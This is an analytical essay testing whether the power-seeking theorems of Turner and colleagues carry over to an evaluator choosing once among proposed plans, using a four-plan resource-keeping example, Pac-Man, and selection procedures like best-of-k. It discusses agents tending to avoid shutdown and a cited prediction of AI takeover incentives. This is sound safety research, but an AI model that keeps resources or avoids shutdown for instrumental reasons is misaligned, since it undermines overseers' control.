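# Do power-seeking theorems apply to a single choice among proposed plans?

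## What does it mean to choose once among proposed plans?

In writing about AI safety, power-seeking means gaining or keeping control over resources or future choices as a step towards some further end. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in certain environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Their agent acts step by step, and each action leads to a new situation in which it acts again. Some proposed AI systems contain no agent of that kind. One component writes a list of plans, another compares them and makes a single choice, and a person or a third component carries out the chosen plan.

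### Drexler's open agency model

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for systems of this sort for several years. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he contrasts them with what he calls the unitary agent, a single system that holds its own goals, makes its own plans (possibly in a form nobody else can read) and carries them out itself. An open agency splits up these jobs. Goals come from outside, as prompts. Generative models, which can produce many outputs from one prompt, propose a range of plans. Separate critics compare the plans and help to select one. Task-specific systems then carry it out in increments, under a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors report back so that people can revise the plan.

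Drexler regards discarding most of the plans as ordinary. People who use an image generator ask for several pictures and keep one, and his essay *The Platform* treats generated plans the same way, adding that a model needs no goals of its own to write them. He has large tasks in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thinks a unitary agent may do perfectly well at driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions follow one another quickly.

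The architecture describes roles, and an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them. Drexler warns against reading it as a proposal for weak components. The two roles that matter here are the *proposer*, which produces candidate plans, and the *evaluator*, which scores them so that one can be chosen.

The word "scores" simplifies what Drexler describes. It fits the engineering case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), where software repeatedly formulates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints. But *Reframing Superintelligence* also describes a human decision maker under time pressure who scans "a menu of presumably excellent options" and goes with a gut feeling. In the later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people advised by AI systems again make the choice. Drexler doubts that one number could capture what such people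 want. Costs, benefits and risks may have no common measure, so he prefers a Pareto test, which rejects an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Several plans can pass this test. The power-seeking theorems concern choices that depend on a numerical parameter such as a reward function, so we can apply them only by treating the critics and the people together as a device that assigns each plan a number and picks the highest.

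Treating the choice as a single event is also a simplification. An open agency revises its plans as reports come in, and each revision involves another selection, so a long enough run of selections starts to look like an agent acting step by step. But in his 2019 report, Drexler recommends applying fixed systems without memory to one problem after another, which makes each decision a single choice made without knowledge of the earlier ones. This is the case to test first, with one selection from one list and no memory.

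A commenter on Drexler's post estimated how much information a single selection can add to a plan. A proposal for an advanced task takes up at least kilobytes, and it would be impractical to read more than about four billion proposals. Picking one out of four billion conveys only 32 bits, or four bytes, about what the selector prefers, so nearly all the content of the winning plan must come from elsewhere. The commenter concluded that generating and selecting contributes little of the model's value, and suggested repeated rounds of feedback instead. The argument seems right about a plan's detail, but it is weaker when applied to power, because a single bit is enough to distinguish a plan that gives resources back from one that does not, provided both are on the list.

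### Choosing an action in every state

The theorems use a different model, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to predict what comes next. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. For each state and action, the model gives the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

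A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in every state, including states the agent may never enter. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each collects, usually multiplying the reward at each later step by a further factor γ between 0 and 1 (the discount rate) so that later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. Turner and colleagues define the environment first, without a reward function, and then ask what optimal policies look like as the reward function varies. All their results about "most" goals are therefore about most reward functions in a fixed environment.

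A selection among proposals needs fewer parts. A *plan* is a complete course of conduct from the start to an outcome. The *menu* is the finite set of plans the evaluator actually sees. A *scoring rule*, written u, gives each outcome a number and plays the part that the reward function plays in an MDP. Since plans can go wrong, each one produces an *outcome lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. If plan p leads to outcome o with probability p(o), an evaluator that maximises expected score selects from the menu M a plan that attains

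$$\max_{p \in M} \sum_o p(o)\,u(o).$$

A policy followed from a given starting state also produces an outcome lottery, so choosing a policy can be compared with choosing a plan. A policy can be seen as a plan that covers every contingency. Someone could choose it once, at the outset, and let a machine execute it without further thought. So the difference between acting step by step and choosing once is smaller than it first appears, at least in theory.

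A "complete course of conduct" is difficult to specify in practice. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long written on AI risk, has objected that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. His example, quoted in a discussion of *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, is a reasoner doing biological experiments, where the later steps depend on results that nobody has yet. A plan for this work must either include a branch for every possible result or hand over at some point to a system that decides along the way, which would reintroduce an agent. A toy example with four plans can ignore this problem, but a drug programme would run into it almost at once.

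### Why control over resources might be worth having

The informal idea behind the theorems is *instrumental convergence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. Agents with very different final goals are therefore likely to pursue the same means.

Even a narrow goal can give a system reason to gather resources. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. Drexler accepts this reasoning, but only for goals that concern the future and have no fixed scope or end date. A translation system's goal is only to translate the sentence it is given, however much intelligence that takes, so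 gathering resources would be a waste. In his later essay, Drexler calls analyses of instrumental convergence "often correct given their conditions" but denies that bounded tasks meet those conditions.

That argument depends on the size of the task and applies to any system that performs it. Another commenter on the 2023 post noted that a designer could also give a unitary agent a deadline and a budget. If bounded tasks are safe, they are presumably safe for both architectures, so they give no reason to prefer the open agency. The example below places no limit on what the scoring rule may reward, in order to isolate the separate question of whether choosing once makes a difference.

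### Four plans

An AI system has a task and some resources for it, such as money and machines. Plan H finishes the task and hands the resources back. Plans K1, K2 and K3 keep control of the resources, and each uses them differently. The K plans are *power-gaining plans*, meaning that each gains or keeps control over resources or future choices as a step towards its outcome. For simplicity, each plan leads with certainty to a different outcome, which has the same name as the plan.

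In the sequential version, an agent starts in a state where it can hand back the resources or keep them. Handing them back ends in outcome H. Keeping them leads to an intermediate state where the agent has control of the resources but has not decided how to use them. From there, three actions lead to K1, K2 and K3. Two first moves and three second moves make six policies (own calculation). Three of the six hand the resources back immediately and differ only in the action they specify for the intermediate state, which they never reach, so the six policies yield four outcomes.

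*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a similar layout in an example based on the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends. If he goes right, he can still reach either a cherry or an apple. A utility function assigns a number to each of the three endings, and the player steers towards the ending with the highest number. Handing the resources back corresponds to going left only in the formal sense that one ending lies that way and several lie the other way. The formalism doesn't make H a bad outcome, and the people who own the money and the machines would presumably prefer it.

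Suppose the scoring rule gives H a 5, K1 a 2, K2 a 9 and K3 a 4. The scores and the calculations based on them are illustrative. An agent that cares only about where it ends up will keep control and then choose the second use, K2. Discounting can change the answer, because K2 takes one step longer to reach than H. If the agent collects the score at every step after arrival and nothing before, K2 beats H only when 9γ > 5, or when γ is above about 0.56. A less patient agent hands the resources back because that is quicker. The rest of the example assumes that the agent is patient enough for only the final outcome to matter, as Turner and Tadepalli assume for Pac-Man.

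The one-shot version has no intermediate state at which anyone decides anything. The evaluator sees some of the four complete plans, applies the same scoring rule and selects the best of those it sees:

| Menu | Selected plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| H, K1, K2, K3 | K2 | 9 |
| H, K1, K3 | H | 5 |
| K1, K3 | K3 | 4 |
| H | H | 5 |

All four rows use the same scoring rule. In the second row, the evaluator hands the resources back, although it would have scored K2 higher if the proposer had included it. In the third, H is missing, so the evaluator selects a power-gaining plan that it ranks below H. The same rule applies to uncertain plans. If K2 worked only half the time and otherwise ended with the resources handed back, its expected score would be 7, halfway between 9 and 5, and it would still win on the full menu.

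The theorems depend on how many outcomes an agent could reach. In the sequential version, the environment makes three of the four outcomes reachable through the action "keep", whether or not anybody has thought of them. The evaluator's options come from the proposer. With four plans, there are fifteen possible non-empty menus (own calculation), of which seven leave out H and one contains only H. The environment does not determine which menu the evaluator gets. A proposer might list everything it can think of, a random handful, or the plans it expects the evaluator to like. Does a theorem about everything an agent can reach still hold when the evaluator can select only from what it was shown?

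## What do the power-seeking theorems for Markov decision processes prove?

Turner and colleagues compare two sets of options that an agent has in one environment. If the larger set contains a relabelled version of the smaller one, the larger set is better for most reward functions. Most of the technical work is in defining "option", "relabelled version" and "most" exactly, and in checking that the agent's other options don't invalidate the comparison. Turner and colleagues also distinguish between an action giving the agent more power and the action being optimal, because neither implies the other.

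### Options as visit distributions

An option in these theorems is a record of where a policy takes the agent. Suppose an agent starts in state s and follows policy π. A visit to a state at step t counts for γ^t, where γ is the discount rate, and adding up the visits gives the *visit distribution*

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state visited at step t and a 0 for every other state. The policy's total value is the sum of each state's weight times its reward. Two policies with the same visit distribution count as the same option, so the six policies in the example with plans H, K1, K2 and K3 give only four options.

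Call the starting state s₀, and call the state where the agent controls the resources C. The options "hand back" and "keep, then K2" have these visit distributions (own calculation):

$$\mathbf{e}_{s_0}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_H,\qquad \mathbf{e}_{s_0}+\gamma\,\mathbf{e}_C+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_{K2}.$$

The extra factor of γ on K2 reflects its one-step delay, which causes trouble further on.

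Turner and colleagues call an option *non-dominated* if it is the unique best choice for at least one reward function and discount rate, and dominated otherwise. Suppose the agent in state C could also toss a fair coin between K1 and K2. The toss can never be better than both, so it is never the unique best choice and is therefore dominated. Turner and colleagues can ignore dominated options because dropping them never lowers the best value the agent can get.

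### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They draw a reward function R at random from a distribution D and ask how well an optimal agent would do from state s. The average answer, with two corrections, is the state's POWER (in capitals, to separate it from the everyday word):

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

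V* is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For the four plans, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in H can only stay there, so H has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent in C can pick the best of three outcomes, so C has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws (own calculation). An action *seeks more POWER* than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. Keeping the resources therefore seeks more POWER than handing them back.

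But the ranking depends on D. If D puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 to H and 0 to everything else, H has the most POWER of any state. To claim that control brings power "in general", we need a way to make statements about many distributions at once.

### Copies, orbits and a count

An *involution* is a permutation, or relabelling, of the states that only swaps pairs of states and leaves the others alone, so applying it twice restores the original labels. A set of options B contains a *copy* of a set A if some involution turns A into a subset of B. For example, swapping H with K1 turns {H} into {K1}, which is a subset of {K1, K2, K3}, so {K1, K2, K3} contains a copy of {H}.

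The *orbit* of a scoring rule is the set of all rules obtained by permuting which outcome gets which score. Set B beats set A for "most" rules if, in every orbit, the rules that favour B are at least as numerous as those that favour A:

$$\#\{u'\in\mathrm{orbit}(u): B \text{ beats } A\}\;\ge\;\#\{u'\in\mathrm{orbit}(u): A \text{ beats } B\}\quad\text{for every } u.$$

This definition is stronger than ordinary usage because it must hold in each orbit separately, whatever scores one begins with, but weaker because an even split satisfies it. Each result therefore has a second clause giving an extra condition under which the reverse inequality fails, so that B is strictly ahead in at least one orbit. Turner and colleagues also permute whole distributions over reward functions in the same way, which lets them state results about POWER. A distribution concentrated on one known reward function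 is a special case.

For example, suppose that only the final outcomes of the four plans matter. There are 24 ways to assign the scores 9, 5, 4 and 2 to those outcomes. Each outcome gets the 9 in six of them, because the other three scores can be arranged in six ways. H therefore ranks first in six assignments, and K1, K2 or K3 ranks first in the other 18, so keeping control is optimal in three quarters of the assignments (own calculation).

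A direct count works only because the example is so small. The general proof uses swaps. Start with any rule that puts H first and exchange H's score with that of one K outcome:

| Rule | H | K1 | K2 | K3 | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Hand back |
| Swap H and K1 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Keep |
| Swap H and K2 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | Keep |
| Swap H and K3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 | Keep |

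The third row is the scoring rule from the original example. Each of the six rules that put H first produces three rules that put a K outcome first. No rule is produced twice, because undoing the swap leads back to a single starting rule. The 24 rules therefore fall into six groups of four, each with one rule that favors handing back and three that favor keeping (own calculation).

For larger sets of options, write V_A(u) for the best value available in A under rule u, and φ for the swap. Suppose A is ahead, so that V_A(u) > V_B(u). Then

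$$V_B(\varphi u)\;\ge\;V_A(u)\;>\;V_B(u)\;\ge\;V_A(\varphi u).$$

The first step holds because B contains a relabelled version of every option in A. The last step holds because the swap also works in reverse, so after it each option in A is worth what its counterpart in B was worth before. This is why the definition of a copy requires an involution. So every rule that favours A has a partner that favours B, and no two rules share a partner.

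Turner and colleagues permute rewards over all states, including those the agent only passes through. This leaves the shares in the example unchanged. If s₀ and C have reward 0, there are 360 distinct assignments, and H has the highest of the four final rewards in 90 of them (own calculation).

### Results that hold at any discount rate

By Proposition 6.6, if the options at state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate γ. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions.

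Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Let a and a′ be two actions at state s, and suppose that the options open to policies that take a contain a copy of the options open to policies that take a′. Two conclusions follow, each with its own extra condition:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s (or an action with the same effect), then a is optimal at least as often as a′ for most reward functions.

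If, in addition, a offers a non-dominated option outside the copy, both reverse statements fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The ban on returning is there because the comparison covers only policies that take a′ every time they are in s, while POWER at the next state covers all policies, including one that goes back to s and takes a instead. If the agent could go back, a′ would close off much less than it appears to in the comparison.

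The condition on other actions is easier to overlook. Consider a smaller choice between three first moves, where one leads to H, one leads to K1, and the third is a gamble with equal chances of K1 and K2. The set {K1} is a copy of {H}, but the first two moves aren't optimal equally often. Across the six ways of assigning the scores 0, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, the move to H is best three times, the move to K1 twice and the gamble once (own calculation). K1 does worse because a rule that gives it a good score also improves the gamble, which is then sometimes the best move. If the third move led to K2 with certainty, each move would be best twice. So the swap that matches two options must also leave the other options unchanged.

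Similarity is the most demanding condition, since the copy must match in timing and in probabilities. The original four-plan example actually fails it. Handing back leads straight to H, while keeping takes the agent through C first, and no relabelling turns a one-step route into a two-step route. If the agent collects scores as in the earlier discounting example, the number of rules that favour keeping depends on γ (own calculation):

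| Discount rate γ | Rules out of 24 for which keeping is optimal |
|---|---|
| above 5/9 | 18 |
| between 4/9 and 5/9 | 12 |
| between 2/9 and 4/9 | 6 |
| below 2/9 | 0 |

Adding one waiting state between s₀ and H restores the symmetry. The involution then swaps the waiting state with C, and H with K1. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies, and the count is 18 at every discount rate between 0 and 1 (own calculation). Turner and colleagues concede that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

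### Results for agents that care about the long run

A second group of results covers agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. A delay before reaching an outcome does not change this average, which depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Turner and colleagues call these shares a *recurrent state distribution*. The four-plan example has four such distributions, one for staying forever in each outcome.

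Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that the agent can bring about from the same starting state. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the non-dominated distributions outside both sets share no states with those inside them. Then for most reward functions, D is average-optimal at least as often as D′. If D has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the same claim with D and D′ swapped is false. Like the condition on other actions in Proposition 6.9, the condition on shared states lets the proof swap rewards inside the two sets without affecting anything outside them. In the example, D is {K1, K2, K3}, D′ is {H}, and nothing lies outside the two sets, so the theorem applies without the extra waiting state.

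Corollary 6.14 has the weakest conditions. Suppose an agent can reach two states and remain in either forever. Then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than the first state is average-optimal at least as often as ending up in it. If a third such state is available, the reverse does not hold. The first state can be any of them, so the corollary applies to K2 as well as H, and 18 of the 24 rules also avoid K2 (own calculation). H differs because one first move commits the agent to it, whereas an agent that keeps control has not yet committed to K2.

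Turner and colleagues use the same reasoning for shutdown. If shutdown is a state with no exit, an agent can end up elsewhere only by never entering it. Average-optimal agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown if they physically can and the model contains other states they can end up in.

### Several copies

The 2021 theorems by Turner and colleagues use a single swap, so they guarantee only that D is no worse than D′ for at least half of each orbit. A year later, Turner and Tadepalli proved that more copies of D′ within D strengthen the tendency. If D contains n copies of D′, and the condition on shared states holds, then in every orbit the reward functions that favour D outnumber those that favour D′ by at least n to one. D is therefore no worse than D′ for at least n/(n+1) of each orbit.

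The definition of "n copies" also requires each swap to turn D′ into one copy and leave the other copies unchanged, so that the proof never counts a reward function twice. Swapping H with K1, for example, leaves K2 and K3 unchanged. With three copies, the guarantee is three to one, the same ratio as the 18 to 6 in the count.

In the full Pac-Man game, survival keeps a great many endings available. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death average-optimal in this game, but they do not calculate the figure.

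The theorem's guarantee can be weaker than the actual ratio when the larger set's size is not a multiple of the smaller's. With two ways of handing back and three ways of keeping, the larger set contains only one full copy of the smaller, so the theorem guarantees no more than an even split. Counting the 120 assignments of five distinct scores gives 72 to 48 in favor of keeping, or three to two (own calculation). Turner and Tadepalli conjecture but do not prove that a ratio of this kind holds generally, including for uncertain options.

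### What the results leave out

The 2021 theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent always knows the current state. Most real tasks are only partly observable, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and trained systems rarely follow optimal policies. The researchers expect the main conclusions to generalise anyway, but they do not prove this.

Irregular randomness also keeps the theorem from applying, because it breaks similarity. Suppose K1, K2 and K3 fail at different rates, and each failure ends with the resources handed back. H is certain and the K plans are not, so no relabelling turns H into any of them. The count is still 18 to 6, because a K plan with some chance of success beats H exactly when its intended outcome scores higher than H's (own calculation). The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so its conclusion can hold even when they fail.

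Assuming optimality also means assuming that the agent has found all its options. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has an astronomical number of actions. An agent can easily reach two final states by going left. It can reach three by going right, but two of those each require one particular action. By Proposition 6.6, the right side has more POWER for most distributions. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the left side is more useful to it. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about. Omitting a plan from a menu has a similar effect to the agent never finding an action.

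Theorem 6.13 and its corollary describe where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still cross it. An action that leads to more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment with independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The two measures can rank actions differently because POWER measures how good the agent's best option is on average, while the probability of optimality measures how often an action leads to the best option. They agree for average-reward agents at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The choice between handing back and keeping is a fork of this kind.

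The theorems are also narrower than some of the claims made alongside them. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) says he proves "reasonably broad conditions" for instrumental convergence. He then predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction relies on assumptions about the real world that no theorem about a finite MDP can establish. By contrast, the 2021 paper states that its results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

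For a single choice among proposed plans, the conditions to test are these:

1. The available options depend on the environment alone. Permuting the scores changes which option is best but neither adds nor removes one.
2. The set of power-gaining options contains a copy of the alternative set, with matching probabilities and, where delay matters, matching timing. An n-to-one ratio needs n copies.
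3. The swaps leave the agent's other useful options unchanged.
4. The agent selects an option that is optimal under its scoring rule, out of everything it could reach.
5. Scores belong to states or outcomes, and any outcome can receive any of the scores.
6. "Most" counts every rule in an orbit equally, however likely anyone is to build it.
7. The environment is finite, and the agent knows which state it is in.

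## Is there a version of the theorems for a single choice?

Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper on retargetable decision-makers gives a single-choice version in an appendix. This version drops states, actions and time, and applies to a procedure that picks once from a finite set C of outcome lotteries. An outcome can be a state in an MDP, a whole history, or the receipt of a physical item. The visit distributions of the earlier theorems are one kind of outcome lottery, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start is a special case of the single choice.

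In the four-plan example, C contains H, K1, K2 and K3. The smaller set A contains only H, and the larger set B contains the three K plans. The example no longer needs a waiting state to make it symmetrical, because nothing in the model takes time. Delay matters only if the outcomes are defined to include it, for instance by treating "K2 next year" and "K2 in ten years" as different outcomes.

These results also drop the assumption that the procedure selects the best option. A weaker property, retargetability, takes its place.

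### Retargetability and the counting proof

Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a procedure with parameter θ selects something from the set X. The parameter can be anything that relabelling can act on; for an evaluator, it is the scoring rule. A parameter favours B if p(B | θ) > p(A | θ), and favours A if the inequality is reversed.

A procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some relabelling turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. In each orbit, the parameters that favour B are then at least as numerous as those that favour A. To get a ratio, Turner and Tadepalli require n relabellings φ₁, …, φₙ for each orbit, which must meet three conditions for every parameter θ in the orbit that favours A:

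1. Each relabelled parameter φᵢθ favours B.
2. Each φᵢθ belongs to the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Two different relabellings never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points that favour A.

Let O_A be the parameters in an orbit that favour A, and O_B those that favour B. The proof of their Theorem 3.6 is one line:

$$|O_B|\;\ge\;\Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_i O_A\Big|\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\varphi_i O_A|\;=\;n\,|O_A|.$$

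The first two conditions put every relabelled parameter inside O_B, which gives the inequality. The third condition keeps the n groups from overlapping, so their sizes add up. Each group is as large as O_A because a relabelling never merges two parameters into one. In the four-plan example, the swaps of H with K1, K2 and K3 are three such relabellings.

The proof doesn't assume that a high score is good, or even that the parameter contains scores. In one of the paper's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the decision rule selects from A if the number is 1 and from B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the selection from A to B, so the numbers that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by five to one (own calculation).

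A procedure that always selects from A, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable. The theorem would therefore not apply to an evaluator that handed back the resources regardless of its scores. A procedure that always selects from B automatically meets the definition, even though it can't be retargeted in the ordinary sense, because no parameter favours A and so there is nothing to redirect.

The second condition matters when designers would consider only certain scoring rules. If all of those rules rank H first, the swapped rules are not among them, and the theorem gives no ratio.

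### A condition on the options

Checking these conditions directly would require knowing what a procedure selects under a great many parameters. Theorem A.13 replaces this check with a condition on the options, for procedures whose selection probabilities depend only on the number of options and their expected scores. If B contains n copies of A, and each of the n swaps maps C onto itself, then in every orbit the scoring rules that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one.

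The proof relies on the procedure being *label-symmetric*, which means that relabelling the plans and the scores together relabels the output in the same way. If someone swaps two outcomes in every plan and swaps their scores too, every plan keeps its expected score. Since the swap leaves C as a whole unchanged, it follows that p(φX | φu) = p(X | u). Now take a rule u that favours A, and let Bᵢ be the copy of A that the swap φᵢ produces. Then

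$$p(B\mid\varphi_i u)\ge p(B_i\mid\varphi_i u)=p(A\mid u)>p(B\mid u)\ge p(B_i\mid u)=p(A\mid\varphi_i u),$$

so the swapped rule favours B. The argument has the same shape as the one for optimal policies, with selection probabilities in place of values.

It remains to show that two swaps never lead to the same rule. Suppose they did, so that φᵢu = φⱼv = w, where u and v both favour A. Under w, the copy Bᵢ has the probability that A had under u. But φⱼ leaves Bᵢ unchanged, so Bᵢ has the same probability under w as under v. That probability is at most p(B | v), which is less than p(A | v) because v favours A. Hence p(A | u) < p(A | v). The same argument with u and v exchanged gives p(A | v) < p(A | u), a contradiction.

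The requirement that the swaps map C onto itself is easy to violate. In the earlier choice between H, K1 and an even gamble between K1 and K2, swapping H with K1 turns the gamble into one between H and K2. That gamble is not among the options, so the theorem does not apply. With the original four plans, every swap of two outcomes leaves C unchanged.

An evaluator might also rank plans without giving them numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, some scoring rule ranks the lotteries in the same order by expected score. The rule is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Relabelling the outcomes in such an ordering relabels the scoring rule in the same way, so an orbit of orderings corresponds one to one with an orbit of rules. If three quarters of the rules put a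 K plan first, so do three quarters of the orderings.

Drexler's Pareto test leaves some pairs of plans unranked, so it is not a preference ordering of this kind, but the general argument still covers one version of it. Suppose several critics each score the outcomes, and someone picks at random from the plans that pass the test. Relabelling the plans and all the critics' scores together relabels the surviving plans, so the procedure is label-symmetric, and the n-to-one ratio follows by the same steps (own argument). The power-seeking results therefore don't depend on combining the critics' scores into a single number. The symmetry would break if a person instead searched the surviving plans for the one that returns the resources.

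### Maximisers, minimisers and procedures in between

Proposition A.11 applies the condition on C to seven procedures. Besides choosing the best option, with two ways of handling ties, the list contains the following:

- choosing the worst option
- *Boltzmann* choice, where an option's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected score divided by a "temperature" T
- *satisficing*, or choosing at random among the options that reach a threshold
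- *quantilising*, or choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of the options
- drawing k options at random and choosing the best of them

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate four of these procedures with the Pac-Man example. The scores 10, 5 and 0 go to three outcomes: death by ghost, the cherry and the apple. There are six ways to assign them, and death gets each score in two of the six. These are the probabilities that each procedure selects death:

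| Score of death | Number of rules | Maximising | Minimising | Boltzmann (T = 1) | Satisficing (threshold 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | under 0.001 | 0 |

The maximiser and the minimiser each choose to survive under four of the six rules, but not the same four. Boltzmann choice at this temperature is almost the same as maximising.

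Under satisficing, two outcomes always reach the threshold, and when one of them is death, the procedure is equally likely to choose death or a fruit. This produces a tie under four of the six rules, and survival is strictly more likely under the other two. The paper's caption is therefore wrong to say that all four procedures favour survival under two thirds of the rules. The theorem still holds for satisficing because it requires only that at least twice as many rules favour survival as favour death, and no rule favours death.

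Each of the four probability columns averages exactly one third over the six rules (own calculation). If a label-symmetric procedure always selects an option, and each option leads with certainty to a different outcome, every option's selection probability averages one divided by the number of options. This is because the full set of relabellings puts each outcome in each position equally often. With four plans, H averages one quarter under any such procedure (own calculation).

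### What the quality of the selection changes

An evaluator that picks the best of the four plans selects H under the six scoring rules that rate it highest. An evaluator that picks the worst plan because of a sign error selects H under the six rules that rate it lowest. An evaluator that ignores the scores selects H a quarter of the time under each of the 24 rules. The difference between these evaluators would matter a great deal to anyone affected by the results, but all three satisfy the theorem with the same ratio, because the ratio depends on the number of K plans per H plan.

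Making the evaluator less thorough therefore doesn't remove the tendency by itself. Satisficing and quantilising have some appeal as ways to avoid extreme plans, but the tendency over scoring rules remains when the options have the required symmetry. Nor is the tendency evidence of skill, since a random chooser shows it more consistently than a maximiser does, favouring the K plans under every rule. An argument from Theorem A.13 to a warning about highly capable planners needs a separate premise about capability.

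Calling a single choice power-seeking also needs some justification. In the Pac-Man game, Turner and Tadepalli call going right power-seeking because a living player keeps more options open. An evaluator that selects K2 rules out K1 and K3 at the same moment, so it keeps none of its own options open. The K plans count as power-gaining because of what they involve, which the theorem doesn't take into account. It proves only that the selected plan tends to come from the larger set, and somebody has to check separately that the plans in that set are the ones that gain power.

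In his dissertation, Turner summarises the quantitative result as showing that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as more power is at stake. The theorem is stated in terms of n, the number of copies. If the resources had nine possible uses instead of three, nine tenths of the rules would favour keeping them (own calculation). But n also rises if someone describes one use in more detail and counts the variants as separate outcomes, which gives no one more power.

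### Drawing k plans and choosing the best

The fifth item in Proposition A.11, *best-of-k*, is the closest to a setup with a proposer and an evaluator. It draws k options from C uniformly at random, with replacement, and selects the one with the highest expected score, breaking ties at random. Because draws can repeat, the menu may hold fewer than k different plans. C is the pool that the proposer draws from, and the evaluator sees only the draws.

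Suppose the proposer draws two of the four plans. There are 16 equally likely ordered pairs. If H has the highest score, it wins whenever it appears, which happens in seven pairs. If H ranks second, it wins when it appears without the top plan, which happens in five. The chance that the evaluator selects H depends on H's rank and on k as follows (own calculation):

| Draws (k) | H ranks first | H ranks second | H ranks third | H ranks last |
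|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

With one draw, the procedure chooses at random, and with many draws it approaches a maximiser. Each row averages one quarter, apart from rounding. With one or two draws, all 24 rules favour the K plans, including the six that rate H highest, because H is drawn less than half the time. From three draws upwards, those six rules favour H and the other 18 favour the K plans, the same split as for a maximiser. Under the original scoring rule, where H scores 5 and ranks second behind K2, H is most likely to be chosen at k = 2, because K2 is often not drawn and H outscores the other two plans.

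The proof pairs up possible draws. Swapping H with K1 turns the draw (H, K3) into (K1, K3). If H and K1 also swap scores, the swap turns the winner of the first draw into the winner of the second. The two draws must also be equally likely for the probabilities to match. They are, because every option in C has the same chance of being drawn and the swap maps C onto itself. This step would fail if the proposer wrote K1 ten times as often as H. Nothing ensures that a generative model produces plans equally often, so item five describes an idealised proposer.

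Drawing uniformly from C is a stronger assumption than it looks, because C is a set of outcome lotteries and several written plans can have the same lottery. If a proposer had three differently worded versions of H and one version of each K plan, drawing a written plan at random would produce H half the time, although H is only one of the four elements of C (own calculation). Drawing uniformly from the written plans is the same as drawing uniformly from C only if every lottery in C has the same number of written plans.

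### Scoring actions and scoring outcomes

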